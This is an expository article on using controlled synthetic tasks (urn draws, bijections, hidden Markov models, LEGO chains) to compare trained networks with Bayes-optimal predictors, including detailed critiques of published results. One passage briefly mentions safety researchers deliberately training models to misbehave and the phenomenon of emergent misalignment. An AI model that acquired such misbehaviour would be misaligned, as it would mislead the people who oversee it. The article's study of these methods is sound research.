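# Controlled synthetic tasks as an experimental method for studying how neural networks learn and predict

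## What a controlled synthetic task environment is

A controlled synthetic task environment is an experimental set-up for studying how neural networks learn. A researcher writes a program that generates data by known rules, trains small networks on its output, and compares their predictions with the best possible predictions from the same data. The networks are usually scaled-down versions of those behind commercial language models. The data can be as simple as the colours of balls drawn from an urn, but the researcher knows exactly what process produced each piece, which nobody knows for text collected from the web.

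### Networks, loss and training

Most of these experiments use networks that predict the next token. A token is one unit from a fixed vocabulary, such as a word or part of a word in a language model, or "red" or "blue" in an experiment with balls. The network takes the tokens so far and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Its output depends on its weights (or parameters), the numbers that describe the connections inside it. Large language models have billions or even trillions of weights. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that researchers have no idea how to choose good values in advance. They start from random values and let training improve them.

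Training usually minimises cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came. The loss is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. If a network gives "red" a probability of 0.68, its loss is 0.56 bits if the ball is red and 1.64 bits if it is blue. If it gives "red" a probability of 0.99 and the ball is blue, its loss is 6.6 bits. Confident mistakes therefore produce a large loss, and the average loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the best available forecast. The gradient of the loss on a batch of sequences, computed with calculus, shows which way to change each weight to lower the loss, and an optimiser moves all the weights a small step accordingly. Training repeats this step thousands or millions of times. The researcher occasionally saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, to test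 the network later as it was at that point in training.

A network's starting weights come from a random number generator, which is initialised with a number called the random seed. The seed can have a large effect on the final loss. *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) trained pairs of networks that differed only in their seeds. On one of the harder tasks, where the structure of the data is hidden and changes with every sequence, the two four-layer networks in a pair ended with an extra loss of 0.107 and 0.056 bits per token, measured against a predictor that knows the hidden values. A researcher who had trained only one of them could have misjudged the architecture's extra loss by a factor of nearly two.

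The architecture in most of this work is the transformer. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, a vector, for every position in the sequence. The vector begins as a code for the token and its place, and each layer adds something to it; researchers call the running total the residual stream. Within a layer, attention carries information between positions. Position $i$ computes a query $q_i$, each position $j$ up to $i$ supplies a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$, and position $i$ receives the weighted average

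$$\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Several of these attention heads work side by side, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each position's vector separately. After the last layer a final linear map turns the vector into scores for the possible next tokens, and normalising the scores gives probabilities.

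After training, a network's weights are fixed, but its predictions can still improve as the input grows longer, because a longer input contains more evidence. Improving predictions this way, from examples in the input, is called in-context learning. It is why a user can show a large language model a few worked examples of an unfamiliar task and get a sensible answer to the next one.

### The five parts

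In a controlled synthetic task environment, a generator produces every training and test sequence. The generator is a program or probability distribution with known rules, and it has control parameters, settings that the experimenter can change while holding the rest fixed. It draws new sequences for each training update, so the network gains little by storing old ones. The experimenter compares the network's predictions with those of a reference predictor, an explicit rule whose predictions can be computed exactly. This is usually the Bayes-optimal predictor, which minimises expected loss for someone who knows the generator but not its hidden values. The experimenter makes these comparisons at a series of checkpoints during training as well as at the end.

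The simplest example is an urn of red and blue balls. The generator draws the proportion of red balls, $\theta$, uniformly between 0 and 1, then draws balls with replacement and records the sequence of colours. It draws a new $\theta$ for each sequence. The network receives only the colours, not $\theta$. Feder and Urbanke ran this experiment on a two-layer transformer with 116,736 weights, using a biased coin instead of an urn. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) uses the same generator with a separately built two-layer network. A few lines of code specify the data completely, which is one attraction of the method.

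What should a perfect predictor do here? Suppose it has seen $n$ balls, $n_1$ of them red and $n_0$ blue. Averaged over all possible urns, the probability of that particular sequence is

$$\int_0^1 \theta^{n_1}(1-\theta)^{n_0}\,d\theta=\frac{n_1!\,n_0!}{(n+1)!}.$$

The best prediction for red is the probability of the sequence with one more red ball divided by the probability of the sequence so far, which equals $(n_1+1)/(n+2)$. It is 1/2 before any ball is drawn, and as red, red, blue are drawn it becomes 2/3, 3/4 and then 3/5. Someone who could look into the urn would do better, but no one who sees only the balls can, at least on average over urns. A network that reproduces these predictions must have learned the rule in its weights during training, because the "+1" and "+2" reflect how the generator mixes urns. It must also use the counts from the current sequence, which is in-context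 learning.

Feder and Urbanke's network came very close. Summed over 256 predictions, its loss differed from that of the exact rule by −0.0002 bits, with a standard error of 0.0014. (The true difference cannot be negative; the minus sign is sampling noise.)

Each of their 20,000 updates used 64 fresh sequences, 1.28 million in all. A fresh sequence is newly drawn but may repeat an earlier one. Some urns are almost entirely blue, and by the formula above, a sequence of 257 blue balls has a probability of 1/258, so it probably appeared about 5,000 times. The repetition does no harm, since the generator produces it at the proper rate and the reference predictor takes it into account.

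The control parameter is how the generator mixes urns. Instead of a uniform draw, it can use a symmetric Beta distribution with setting $\beta$, where a large $\beta$ gives mostly half-and-half urns and a small one gives urns of nearly one colour. The best prediction is then $(n_1+\beta)/(n+2\beta)$. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) derives this formula for the more general case of Markov chains, in which the next symbol depends on the ones just before it. After a single red ball, the correct probability of another red is 0.52 if $\beta=10$, 0.67 if $\beta=1$ and 0.92 if $\beta=0.1$. The experimenter can therefore change the correct forecast greatly without changing the evidence, and knows what it is in each case.

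The generator could also have just two kinds of urn, 80% red and 20% red, equally likely. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) works through this case. One red ball raises the probability of the red-heavy urn from 0.5 to 0.8, and the probability that the next ball is red from 0.5 to 0.68, close to the 0.67 under the uniform mixture. After ten reds in a row, the two-urn predictor gives red a probability of 0.80, while the uniform one gives 0.92. Feder and Urbanke trained one network on each mixture and tested both on sequences from 80% and 20% sources. Over 256 predictions, the total loss of the network trained on two kinds of urn was 2.293 bits lower than the other's, nearly the same as the 2.290-bit difference between the two exact predictors.

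Feder and Urbanke scored their coin networks only at the final checkpoint, so this example doesn't include measurement over training. It could easily be added by saving the weights at intervals and computing the same gap for each copy. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, followed urn networks through training. In their version, the generator fixes a limited number of urns at the outset and draws every sequence from one of them, so the network is trained on new sequences from the same urns. The network can then be compared with two reference predictors, one based only on those urns and one based on the full range of possible urns. Which of the two it resembles depends on how many urns there are and how long it has trained.

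### Similar things that differ

A benchmark is a set of test items for scoring models that someone else has already trained. The items may be synthetic. *SHELF* (2026), for example, is a benchmark of generated bibliographic documents. It includes unlikely combinations of properties to separate ones that usually occur together, which is similar in purpose to a control parameter. But the models it tests were trained on other data, so no one can compute how an ideal learner trained on that data would answer. Benchmarks are also prone to contamination, in which test items leak into training data. *SHELF* acknowledges that synthetic generation protects against this less than it appears to, and claims only that its released documents are newer than the embedding models it tests. In a synthetic task environment, the researcher creates the entire training set, so test items cannot leak in from an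 unknown source.

Most often, though, the phrase "synthetic data" refers to text that one language model writes to improve the training of another. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compares ways of rephrasing web pages for this purpose, using more than ten million documents in one configuration. Such text has no exact reference predictor, because although the rephrasing model's probabilities can be computed, the original web pages come from a process that nobody can write down.

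*Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) is a borderline case. The experiment replaces 1% of a 100-million-token training set of web text with model-written text built around chosen grammatical patterns, and keeps every other setting constant. This is a controlled comparison, but the other 99% of the text has no known generator, so researchers can't determine how well a network could possibly have done.

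Some researchers skip training and write a network's weights by hand to prove that an architecture can perform a given computation. For the urn, a head that attends equally to all earlier positions could compute the fraction of red balls, the position would give $n$, and the feed-forward part would only need to turn the two into $(n_1+1)/(n+2)$. Li, Li and Risteski (2023) point out in *How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure* that training is not guaranteed to find such weights. Hand construction and training work well together, however. Feder and Urbanke cite work on a family of Markov chains in which Zhou and colleagues constructed a transformer that carries out the reference method exactly, and then found that trained transformers with two or more layers can learn the task.

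Li and colleagues' paper shows how an environment differs from a model solved mathematically. They prove what a one-layer transformer learns from documents whose words fall into separate topics. To make the proof possible, they remove the residual connections, assume infinitely long documents, and split training into two stages, with the attention weights frozen in the first. The theorem covers every network that meets these assumptions. To show what happens when some of them fail, they then train actual networks on finite documents from a topic model. They also look for the same patterns in a network trained on Wikipedia.

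Safety researchers sometimes deliberately train a model to misbehave so that they can test detection methods or remedies on a known case. They too design the training data, but they usually start with a large language model already trained on a large, unspecified body of text, and they control only a small amount of further training. The new training can interact with the old in surprising ways. *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (2026) mentions emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow set of examples changes a model's behaviour far outside that set, as one of several cases where training data conveyed more than anyone expected. With an urn and a randomly initialised network, there is no earlier training for the new data to interact with.

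### From artificial grammars to LEGO

The method is older than the transformer. Around 1990, the usual network for sequences was the simple recurrent network, which has a kind of memory because each step also receives the network's internal activations from the previous step. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, tried it on problems ranging from a small logical function spread out over time to the discovery of word classes. Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, trained one by prediction on sentences with nested relative clauses.

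In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988) used a task with nearly all the parts of a controlled synthetic environment. Its strings came from a small artificial grammar, a diagram of states joined by arrows that carry letters. On each of 60,000 trials, they generated a string by choosing between two possible continuations with probability 0.5, and a network with three hidden units had to predict the next letter. Every letter occurs twice in the grammar with different successors, so the last letter alone is not enough to predict the next one. The best prediction is known exactly and gives each permitted letter a probability of 0.5. In *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*, Cleeremans and colleagues (1989) tested a network on 70,000 random strings and counted a letter as predicted if its output exceeded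 0.3. This threshold makes sense only because the right value is 0.5. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues reported that such a network can become a perfect recogniser of the grammar, and they illustrated the phases of learning.

Research on transformers revived the approach in 2022. Feder and Urbanke trace the Bayesian account of in-context learning to two works from that year. Xie and colleagues explained in-context learning as inference about a hidden concept behind the text, and Müller and colleagues trained networks on samples from a chosen distribution until the networks predicted as Bayes' rule would. In *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022) chose small experiments because in large ones "one has little control over the data", which consists of hundreds of billions of tokens harvested from various sources. Control over the data remains a reason to use synthetic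 tasks. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, trained models of up to 6 billion parameters on real text, but they first tested their explanation on synthetic data, where they could specify the distribution of difficulty.

In LEGO (Learning Equality and Group Operations), an input is a shuffled list of assignments such as d=−c; b=−a; c=+b; a=+1, and the network must give the value of each variable, here +1 for a and d and −1 for b and c. The natural method is to start at a and follow the chain. Unlike in the urn task, the input fully determines the answer, so the reference predictor is the right answer. The networks also differ from those in the urn task. BERT and ALBERT are transformers that read the whole input at once and classify each variable instead of predicting a next token. BERT has separate weights for each layer, while ALBERT uses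 the same layer repeatedly.

Zhang and colleagues gave the networks chains of twelve variables and, in one experiment, supplied the correct answers in training for only the first six. BERT then did only somewhat better than chance on the seventh variable. ALBERT was nearly perfect on the seventh and eighth, which fits the idea that repeating a layer helps a network repeat a step. A BERT that had previously trained on ordinary text also reached further along the chain than one starting from random weights. Replacing "=" and "−" with arbitrary symbols made no difference, so familiarity with those signs did not explain the advantage. Zhang and colleagues suspected that it came from two attention patterns, one linking identical tokens and the other linking neighbours. They trained a random network to imitate only those patterns, without any text, and it recovered much of the advantage.

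Networks trained with answers for all twelve variables learned to give them correctly, but they mastered the last variable in the chain before almost all the others. Step-by-step reasoning would have produced the reverse order. The last variable is easy to spot because it appears only once, and its value depends only on whether the number of minus signs is even or odd. Counting signs is a shortcut, a rule that scores well on the training data without computing what the task was meant to require. To test whether the shortcut harmed accuracy on other variables, Zhang and colleagues trained networks on the first five variables and the last, which made the shortcut available, and tested them on the six in between. These networks were markedly less accurate there than networks trained on the first six.

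## Comparing a network with the best possible prediction

Every answer in LEGO is right or wrong, but a prediction in the urn task is a probability, so a network can be slightly off at every position without making an obvious mistake. To judge the network, a researcher needs to know which prediction gives the lowest loss and how to measure how far the network's predictions are from it.

### Why the optimal prediction has the lowest loss

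Suppose the generator draws a hidden value $\theta$, such as the proportion of red balls, and then a sequence. Call the tokens so far the context $c$ and the next token $y$. Someone who knows the generator but not $\theta$ can use Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each $\theta$ is given $c$, and then average the predictions accordingly:

$$p(y\mid c)=\int p(y\mid c,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid c)\,d\theta.$$

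This average is the posterior predictive distribution. For the uniform mixture of urns, it gives red the probability $(n_1+1)/(n+2)$. If a network predicts $q(y\mid c)$ instead, its expected loss after context $c$ is

$$-\sum_y p\log q=-\sum_y p\log p+\sum_y p\log\frac{p}{q}.$$

The first term on the right is the entropy of $p$, the uncertainty that no predictor can remove. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, written $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$. It cannot be negative. Because $\ln x\le x-1$,

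$$\sum_y p\ln\frac{q}{p}\;\le\;\sum_y p\left(\frac{q}{p}-1\right)\;\le\;0,$$

with equality only if $q=p$. The expected loss is therefore lowest when the network outputs the posterior predictive distribution, and any excess loss equals the KL divergence, averaged over the contexts that the generator produces. The loss gap that Feder and Urbanke measured on their urn-like task was thus an estimate of the KL divergence summed over 256 predictions.

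After one red ball, for example, the correct probability of another red is 2/3. If a network gives 3/4, the KL divergence is $\tfrac23\log_2\tfrac{0.667}{0.75}+\tfrac13\log_2\tfrac{0.333}{0.25}=0.025$ bits. Total variation and entropy error are also common measures. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, here 0.083. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two predictions give to any event. Entropy error compares only how uncertain the two predictions are. Their entropies here are 0.918 and 0.811 bits, so the error is 0.107 bits.

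The argument holds for any architecture, so it identifies the target of training but does not show that a particular network can represent that target or that an optimiser will find it. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) contains an early version for networks with memory. It argues that training on many sampled tasks directly minimises an estimate of the expected loss over possible tasks, so a network that fully minimises this estimate is close to optimal.

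The average also gives little weight to contexts that the generator rarely produces. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) trained networks on synthetic documents, each with a hidden concept that governed which tokens followed which. They then tested the networks on prompts that strung together separate examples, a pattern that rarely occurred in the training documents. They proved that an exact Bayesian predictor still converges on the right answer as examples accumulate, provided the examples distinguish the concept clearly enough. In their experiments, larger networks were more accurate on these prompts than smaller ones with the same training loss, which shows that two networks can be equally close to optimal on average and still differ on unusual inputs.

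### Bayesian wind tunnels

Aggarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, built tasks for this comparison and named them Bayesian wind tunnels. Each task has an optimal prediction that is easy to calculate exactly, and too many possible hidden rules for a network to memorise. The group later looked in production language models for the internal patterns it had found in these small networks.

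In the first task, each sequence uses a new random bijection, which assigns each of 20 inputs a different one of 20 outputs. The network sees some input–output pairs and then a new input, whose output it must predict. There are about $2.4\times10^{18}$ possible bijections, and training covers fewer than ten million of them (150,000 updates with 64 sequences each), so a test bijection almost certainly never appeared in training.

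At the $k$th prediction, the network has seen $k-1$ outputs, and the remaining $20-k+1$ are equally likely. The optimal entropy is therefore $\log_2(20-k+1)$. It starts at 4.32 bits and falls to 4.25 after the first pair, a drop of only 0.074 bits. Aggarwal and colleagues describe the curve as falling by one bit with each pair, but this contradicts their formula. The entropy falls by a full bit only when two candidates become one, which never happens in their sequences because they end with two candidates left.

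A transformer with 2.67 million weights had a mean entropy error of 0.003 bits on 2,000 new codes. That is about 4% of the first drop, so the network's predictions reflected even this small amount of evidence. The match is close, but the error is still far larger than the rounding error of single-precision arithmetic (about one part in ten million), to which Aggarwal and colleagues compare it.

The second task is a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes at random from step to step and each state emits symbols with its own probabilities. In a simple example with two urns, one holds 80% red balls and the other 20%, with the rest blue, and someone secretly switches urns with probability 0.1 before each draw after the first. The optimal method for tracking the current urn is the forward algorithm, which repeatedly adjusts the urns' probabilities for a possible switch and then updates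 them using the next ball. If the urns start out equally likely and the first ball is red, the red-heavy urn becomes 80% likely. After allowing for a switch, the probability that the next ball comes from that urn is $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=0.74$. If that ball is blue, the algorithm multiplies each urn's probability by its chance of producing blue, which gives $0.74\times0.2=0.148$ and $0.26\times0.8=0.208$, and rescales the results to sum to one, so the red-heavy urn now has a probability of 0.416. The red and blue balls would have cancelled out exactly if the urns were never switched, but the possibility of a switch gives the more recent ball more weight.

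Aggarwal and colleagues used five hidden states and five symbols. They drew new transition and emission probabilities for every sequence and supplied them in a ten-token header, so the network had to read the probabilities and apply them. Their transformer trained on 20-step sequences and reached an entropy error of 0.000075 bits. The error rose to 0.0125 bits on 30-step sequences and 0.0288 bits on 50-step sequences. They report that the error grows smoothly, with no break at step 20, and take this as strong evidence that the network learned a procedure that works at any position.

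The averages suggest that the error rises steeply just after the training length and slowly after that. In a transformer that predicts from left to right, later symbols cannot affect earlier predictions, so the first 20 steps of a longer sequence should have the same errors as a 20-step sequence, which add up to 0.0015 bits. To match the reported averages, the mean error must then be 0.037 bits over steps 21 to 30 and 0.053 bits over steps 31 to 50. This rise is not surprising, since the network uses learned position codes and training never adjusted the ones beyond step 20. The predictions on long sequences are still far better than those of a network that fails the task, whose error is about 0.4 bits, but they do not show that the procedure is independent of position.

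### Which architecture is best?

Aggarwal and colleagues trained three other kinds of network. An LSTM reads the sequence in order and updates a fixed-size memory through learned gates. Mamba also keeps a fixed-size state, but the current input controls how that state changes. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a stack of feed-forward layers without attention or memory. The researchers also added a third task, associative recall, in which the network sees pairs of cues and targets and must give the target for one of the cues.

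| Architecture | Bijection: entropy error (bits) | Hidden Markov: entropy error (bits) | Recall: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | at chance |

On one account, Bayesian inference consists of three abilities: accumulating evidence, updating a belief to allow for random changes, and retrieving stored items by content. On this account, the transformer has all three, Mamba has the first two, the LSTM has only the first, and the MLP has none.

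But the transformer's error on the hidden Markov task in this table is 0.049 bits, about 650 times that of the transformer described earlier. Aggarwal and colleagues explain that the earlier one, with 2.68 million weights, was optimised for the task, while this one has 2.7 million weights to match the other architectures. If these sizes are right, details of design and training can affect the error far more than the choice between the transformer and Mamba does in this table. But the sizes may be wrong, because the earlier network's listed dimensions (nine layers of width 256, with feed-forward layers of width 1,024) imply about 7.1 million weights, and Aggarwal and colleagues call the 2.7-million-weight network the smaller of the two. Either way, Mamba's error is about half that of one transformer and about 300 times that of the other, so the table shows what these particular training runs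 achieved but can't establish which architecture tracks hidden states better.

The LSTM's failure is also hard to interpret, because the task requires a network both to use the header and to update a belief, and an LSTM could fail at either. Training an LSTM on a single fixed hidden Markov model, which needs no header, would help to separate these two possible causes. Aggarwal and colleagues do limit their claim to their own training protocol, and note that specialised initialisation can improve Mamba's performance on copying tasks.

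Several inconsistencies make the results harder to assess:

- They describe the MLP as receiving the whole context at once, but elsewhere explain its failure at recall by saying that it processes each position independently. An MLP of the second kind could not possibly solve any of the tasks, so its failure would reveal nothing about attention.
- The inputs in the bijection task are supposed never to repeat, yet the description of the results mentions entropy falling to nearly zero when an input repeats. With repeats, $\log_2(20-k+1)$ would no longer be the optimal entropy. The MLP's score also raises this question. A predictor that ignored the context and gave all 20 outputs equal probability would have an average error of 1.11 bits, well below the reported 1.85. Repeated inputs in the test data could explain the difference, because the optimal entropy there is zero.
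- The number of pairs in the recall task is 16 in one place and 64 in another. Choosing at random among the targets shown would give 6.3% or 1.6% accuracy. The LSTM's 0.5%, which they call chance, is lower than both, so it had apparently not even learned to choose from the targets in front of it.
- On the hidden Markov task, they describe the predicted quantity sometimes as the current hidden state and sometimes as the next symbol. These have different entropies. In the urn example, after red and blue, the entropy is 0.979 bits for the current urn and 0.995 for the next ball. The very small error suggests that the actual comparison was consistent. But if the network predicts the hidden state, it must have received the correct states as training labels, whereas the urn networks saw only colours.

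### From matching predictions to Bayesian inference

Matching the optimal entropy at every position does not guarantee that a model performs correct Bayesian inference, although Aggarwal and colleagues write that the two are equivalent. A prediction of 80% red has the same entropy as one of 20% red, but the KL divergence between them is 1.2 bits. In the bijection task, after ten pairs, a network could have exactly the right entropy but always predict wrongly if it spread its probability evenly over the ten outputs already used instead of the ten still unused.

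Training on cross-entropy makes such a perverse solution very unlikely. Aggarwal and colleagues also compared the full distributions in the bijection task, and they report a total variation below 3% and a KL divergence below 0.01 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). But they give the divergence as $\mathrm{KL}(\text{model}\,\|\,\text{Bayes})$, which is infinite whenever the network gives any probability to an output to which the optimal predictor gives zero probability. A transformer's final step gives every output some probability, so the published figure must come from a modified calculation or from the divergence in the opposite direction. The excess loss doesn't have this problem, because it equals $\mathrm{KL}(\text{Bayes}\,\|\,\text{model})$, which is finite here.

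Even if the network's distribution were identical to the Bayes-optimal one, the match would not show how the network computes it. In the bijection task, excluding the outputs already seen and dividing the probability equally among the rest gives the Bayes-optimal prediction exactly, without assigning a probability to any code. This rule can be called Bayesian inference because of its result, but the term then describes only the predictions.

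The hidden Markov task is more complex, but it also allows more than one method. A nine-layer transformer cannot run the forward algorithm one step at a time for 50 steps, because each update needs the result of the previous one and the network has only nine layers to compute them in sequence. It could combine several steps at once, or it could rely mainly on recent symbols. The second method can work well because the influence of earlier states in a random five-state chain usually fades quickly. Determining which method the network uses requires evidence from inside it.

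Predictions can still provide a stronger test than entropy. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* uses predictive Monte Carlo. In the urn task, this means letting a network continue a sequence with balls sampled from its own predictions. The proportion of red in a long continuation is one draw from the distribution over urns that the predictions imply. Many continuations show the whole distribution, which can be compared with the exact posterior. The same procedure works for linear regression and Markov chains. It can detect a network whose next prediction is nearly right but whose longer continuations imply the wrong mixture of urns.

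Aggarwal and colleagues claim the "first empirical proof that transformers can realize exact Bayesian posteriors". Xie and colleagues had already used controlled synthetic data, but their work is only a partial precedent because their theory assumes that the network fits the training distribution perfectly and considers only whether its most probable answer is right, and their experiments report accuracy. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) is a closer precedent. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues trained LSTMs on ten prediction tasks with exact solutions, including coins and categorical variables, and summed the KL divergence between the optimal and learned predictions over 20 steps. The learned predictions were virtually indistinguishable from the optimal ones. They also followed the divergence through training and did the equivalent for four gambling tasks, in which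 a network chooses repeatedly between two slot machines.

Mikulik and colleagues also compared internal states. They learned a map from the optimal predictor's states to the LSTM's, and another in the opposite direction, and checked whether the translated states still gave the right outputs. The wind tunnels add transformers, a task with changing hidden states and a comparison of architectures, but the comparison of neural networks with exact Bayesian predictors is at least five years older. Work by Müller and colleagues in 2022 makes the claim doubtful even for transformers.

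### Choosing between kinds of rule

A harder task can rule out the exclusion shortcut. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) uses a generator that first flips a fair coin to choose between two kinds of code on the numbers 0 to 15. One is a rotation, which adds the same number $c$ to every input and wraps around after 15, and the other is an arbitrary bijection. There are 16 rotations and about $2\times10^{13}$ bijections.

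The first pair doesn't favor either kind of code, because some rotation fits any single pair. After that, a rotation determines each output, whereas an arbitrary bijection gives that output probability 1/15 for the second pair, 1/14 for the third, and so on. The Bayes factor in favor of a rotation is the probability of the observed pairs under a rotation divided by their probability under an arbitrary bijection. After $k$ pairs that fit a rotation, it is $15\times14\times\cdots\times(16-k+1)$.

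| Pairs seen | Bayes factor for rotation | Probability of rotation | Entropy of optimal prediction (bits) | Entropy if only used outputs are excluded (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 2.77 | 3.91 |
| 2 | 15 | 0.938 | 0.53 | 3.81 |
| 3 | 210 | 0.995 | 0.056 | 3.70 |
| 4 | 2,730 | 0.9996 | 0.0055 | 3.58 |
| 5 | 32,760 | 0.99997 | 0.0006 | 3.46 |

After three such pairs, the optimal prediction is almost certain, while a network that only excludes used outputs still has 13 equally likely candidates, so the two methods are easy to tell apart.

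When each number was always represented by the same token, a transformer with 2.8 million weights reached an entropy error of 0.12 bits. Its uncertainty jumped in a single step, as it should, when a later pair contradicted the rotation. Dalal and colleagues then relabelled the numbers at random in every sequence and supplied the key in a header. This makes no difference to the optimal predictor, which can translate the symbols back. The network's error was 1.28 bits, close to the roughly 1.27 bits that the formulas above give for a predictor that only excludes used outputs. The network had apparently learned to exclude used outputs but had learned nothing about rotations.

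Larger networks did hardly any better, with an error of 1.17 bits at 316 million weights. Dalal and colleagues also trained networks on parts of the problem. One learned to use the header to translate symbols perfectly within 1,500 updates. Another, which had to translate and then add, reached only 18.6% accuracy after 150,000 updates, compared with 6.25% for guessing. The networks seem to have difficulty combining the two operations.

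The most useful control relabels the numbers once and keeps the same labels in every sequence. The error was then only 0.009 bits, so the network can learn the task with arbitrary labels as long as their meanings stay the same. To a network that starts from random weights, the token for 3 is as arbitrary as any other symbol, so the original task and the fixed relabelling differ only in name, yet their errors were 0.12 and 0.009 bits. Something else about the training runs must account for this thirteenfold difference, so differences of that size between other conditions may not mean much. The gap between 0.12 and 1.28 bits is more convincing because the failure persisted across network sizes, for 8, 32 and 64 symbols, and through 500,000 updates.

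Relabelling the tokens in every sequence did not increase the error when the rule required no arithmetic. An involution pairs the symbols, so if 3 maps to 9, then 9 maps to 3. To recognise one, a network only has to detect that the current input appeared earlier as an output. When the alternative to involutions was arbitrary bijections, the errors were 0.011 bits with stable tokens and 0.009 with relabelling. Dalal and colleagues also used codes made of three-symbol cycles as the alternative, so that neither kind of code included the other. The errors were then 0.077 bits with stable tokens and 0.076 with relabelling.

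Even with stable tokens, the network failed on rules slightly more complex than rotations. For codes of the form $ax+b$ modulo 17, the error was 1.11 bits, and a network nine times larger did no better. Dalal and colleagues suggest that the required computation is too deep for gradient descent to find. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the relabelling failure. In the rotation task, the network showed no progress for 80,000 updates, then suddenly improved, and showing it more rotations early in training sped this up about fivefold. They didn't try that schedule or longer training on $ax+b$.

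### Matching the reference to the available information

Dalal and colleagues also gave the involution task to five commercial language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The lowest entropy error among these models was 0.55 bits, about 50 times that of the small transformer. They caution that the comparison is unequal because they had to estimate the commercial models' probabilities from a few top candidates or from 20 samples, and because none of those models had been trained on the task.

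A more basic problem is that the reference predictor assumes half of the codes are involutions, while the prompt specifies only that the function is a bijection. Only about one in ten million bijections is an involution, so an ideal reasoner who relied on the prompt and treated all bijections as equally likely would dismiss a few matching pairs as coincidence and score badly. The error therefore does not distinguish poor inference from a different, and possibly reasonable, starting assumption.

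Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, avoid this problem by using a different reference predictor for each level of information. Their generator produces 30 pairs of inputs and numerical outputs. A linear rule relates them at first, and a second, independent rule later replaces it. In training, the change is equally likely to come after any pair from 10 to 20. In the tests, it always comes after pair 12. A network may be told the exact time of the change in advance, the exact time only after the change, the interval in which the change falls, or nothing. The position codes carry this information, so the architecture and the training objective stay the same.

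Dudley and colleagues train with squared error instead of cross-entropy, so the best prediction is a single number, the posterior mean. For a network that is given the exact time of the rule change, the reference predictor fits a regression only to data from the current rule. For a network that isn't, the reference predictor makes a prediction for every possible change point and weights each one by how well that change point explains the data. The first reference would be an unfair standard for the second network, because even a perfect network would fall short of it just after the change if it had not been given the time.

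In both cases, the transformer's average error over 5,000 test sequences closely followed that of its reference predictor. At the change, networks that weren't given its time in advance made errors almost ten times as large as an uninformed guess, because they still applied the old rule. The network that was told of the change just afterwards recovered after one step, while the others needed several more pairs to detect it.

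The network given no explicit information did about as well as the one given the interval in which the change occurred. Dudley and colleagues point out that the change fell in that interval in every training sequence, so the network could learn the interval from the data. A network's information therefore includes any regularities in its training data, and the reference predictor must include them too.

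In another version, the second rule was nearly the negative of the first. Discarding the old data would waste information, so a better reference predictor uses the first rule to form an initial estimate of the second. The transformer also matched this predictor. The general pattern held again when each sequence was the path of a moving system whose dynamics changed partway through.

Dudley and colleagues judge the agreement from error curves, which is less precise than measuring excess loss. They also test only one change point in each task, while the reference predictor averages over eleven, so it is optimal over the whole range but not necessarily for the one tested. A network biased towards early changes could therefore beat it in the test without predicting better overall.

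## Designing the data so that one property varies at a time

The networks in Dudley and colleagues' experiment differed only in the information they received about the change point, so a large difference in their errors had to come from that information. Properties of the data are harder to separate. Making a grammar nest more deeply usually changes several other properties, and the network may be responding to one of those.

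### What has to stay the same

A comparison between two generators is controlled if they differ in one property and match in everything else that could affect the result, including vocabulary, sequence length, token frequencies and entropy. The comparison also uses the same network and optimiser for both.

Two-symbol Markov chains can be made to differ in only one property. Suppose one generator repeats the previous symbol with probability 0.9, which gives sequences like AAAAAABBBB, and another repeats it with probability 0.1, which gives sequences like ABABABBABA. A and B are equally common in both, and the lowest possible average loss per symbol after the first is 0.469 bits in both. If networks consistently learn one faster, the reason must be the difference between repeating and alternating.

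Grammar depth is harder to vary on its own. A generator can produce the strings ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on by adding another layer of nesting with probability $p$ and otherwise stopping. Raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the average depth from 2 to 5, but it also increases the average length from 4 to 10 letters and lowers the best attainable loss from 0.50 to 0.36 bits per letter, because another "a" becomes more likely. The best attainable loss per letter is the same at $p=0.2$ and $p=0.8$, but the strings average 2.5 letters at the first value and 10 at the second.

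Changing one property sometimes unavoidably changes another. Lowering the urn setting $\beta$ leaves the vocabulary, the length and the overall frequency of red unchanged, but it produces more urns of nearly one colour, which are easier to predict. Even a predictor that knows the urn's exact proportions has an average loss of 0.96 bits per ball at $\beta=10$ and 0.19 at $\beta=0.1$. The researcher can still calculate the best possible loss for each setting and compare how far each network is from it.

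### Four families of generators

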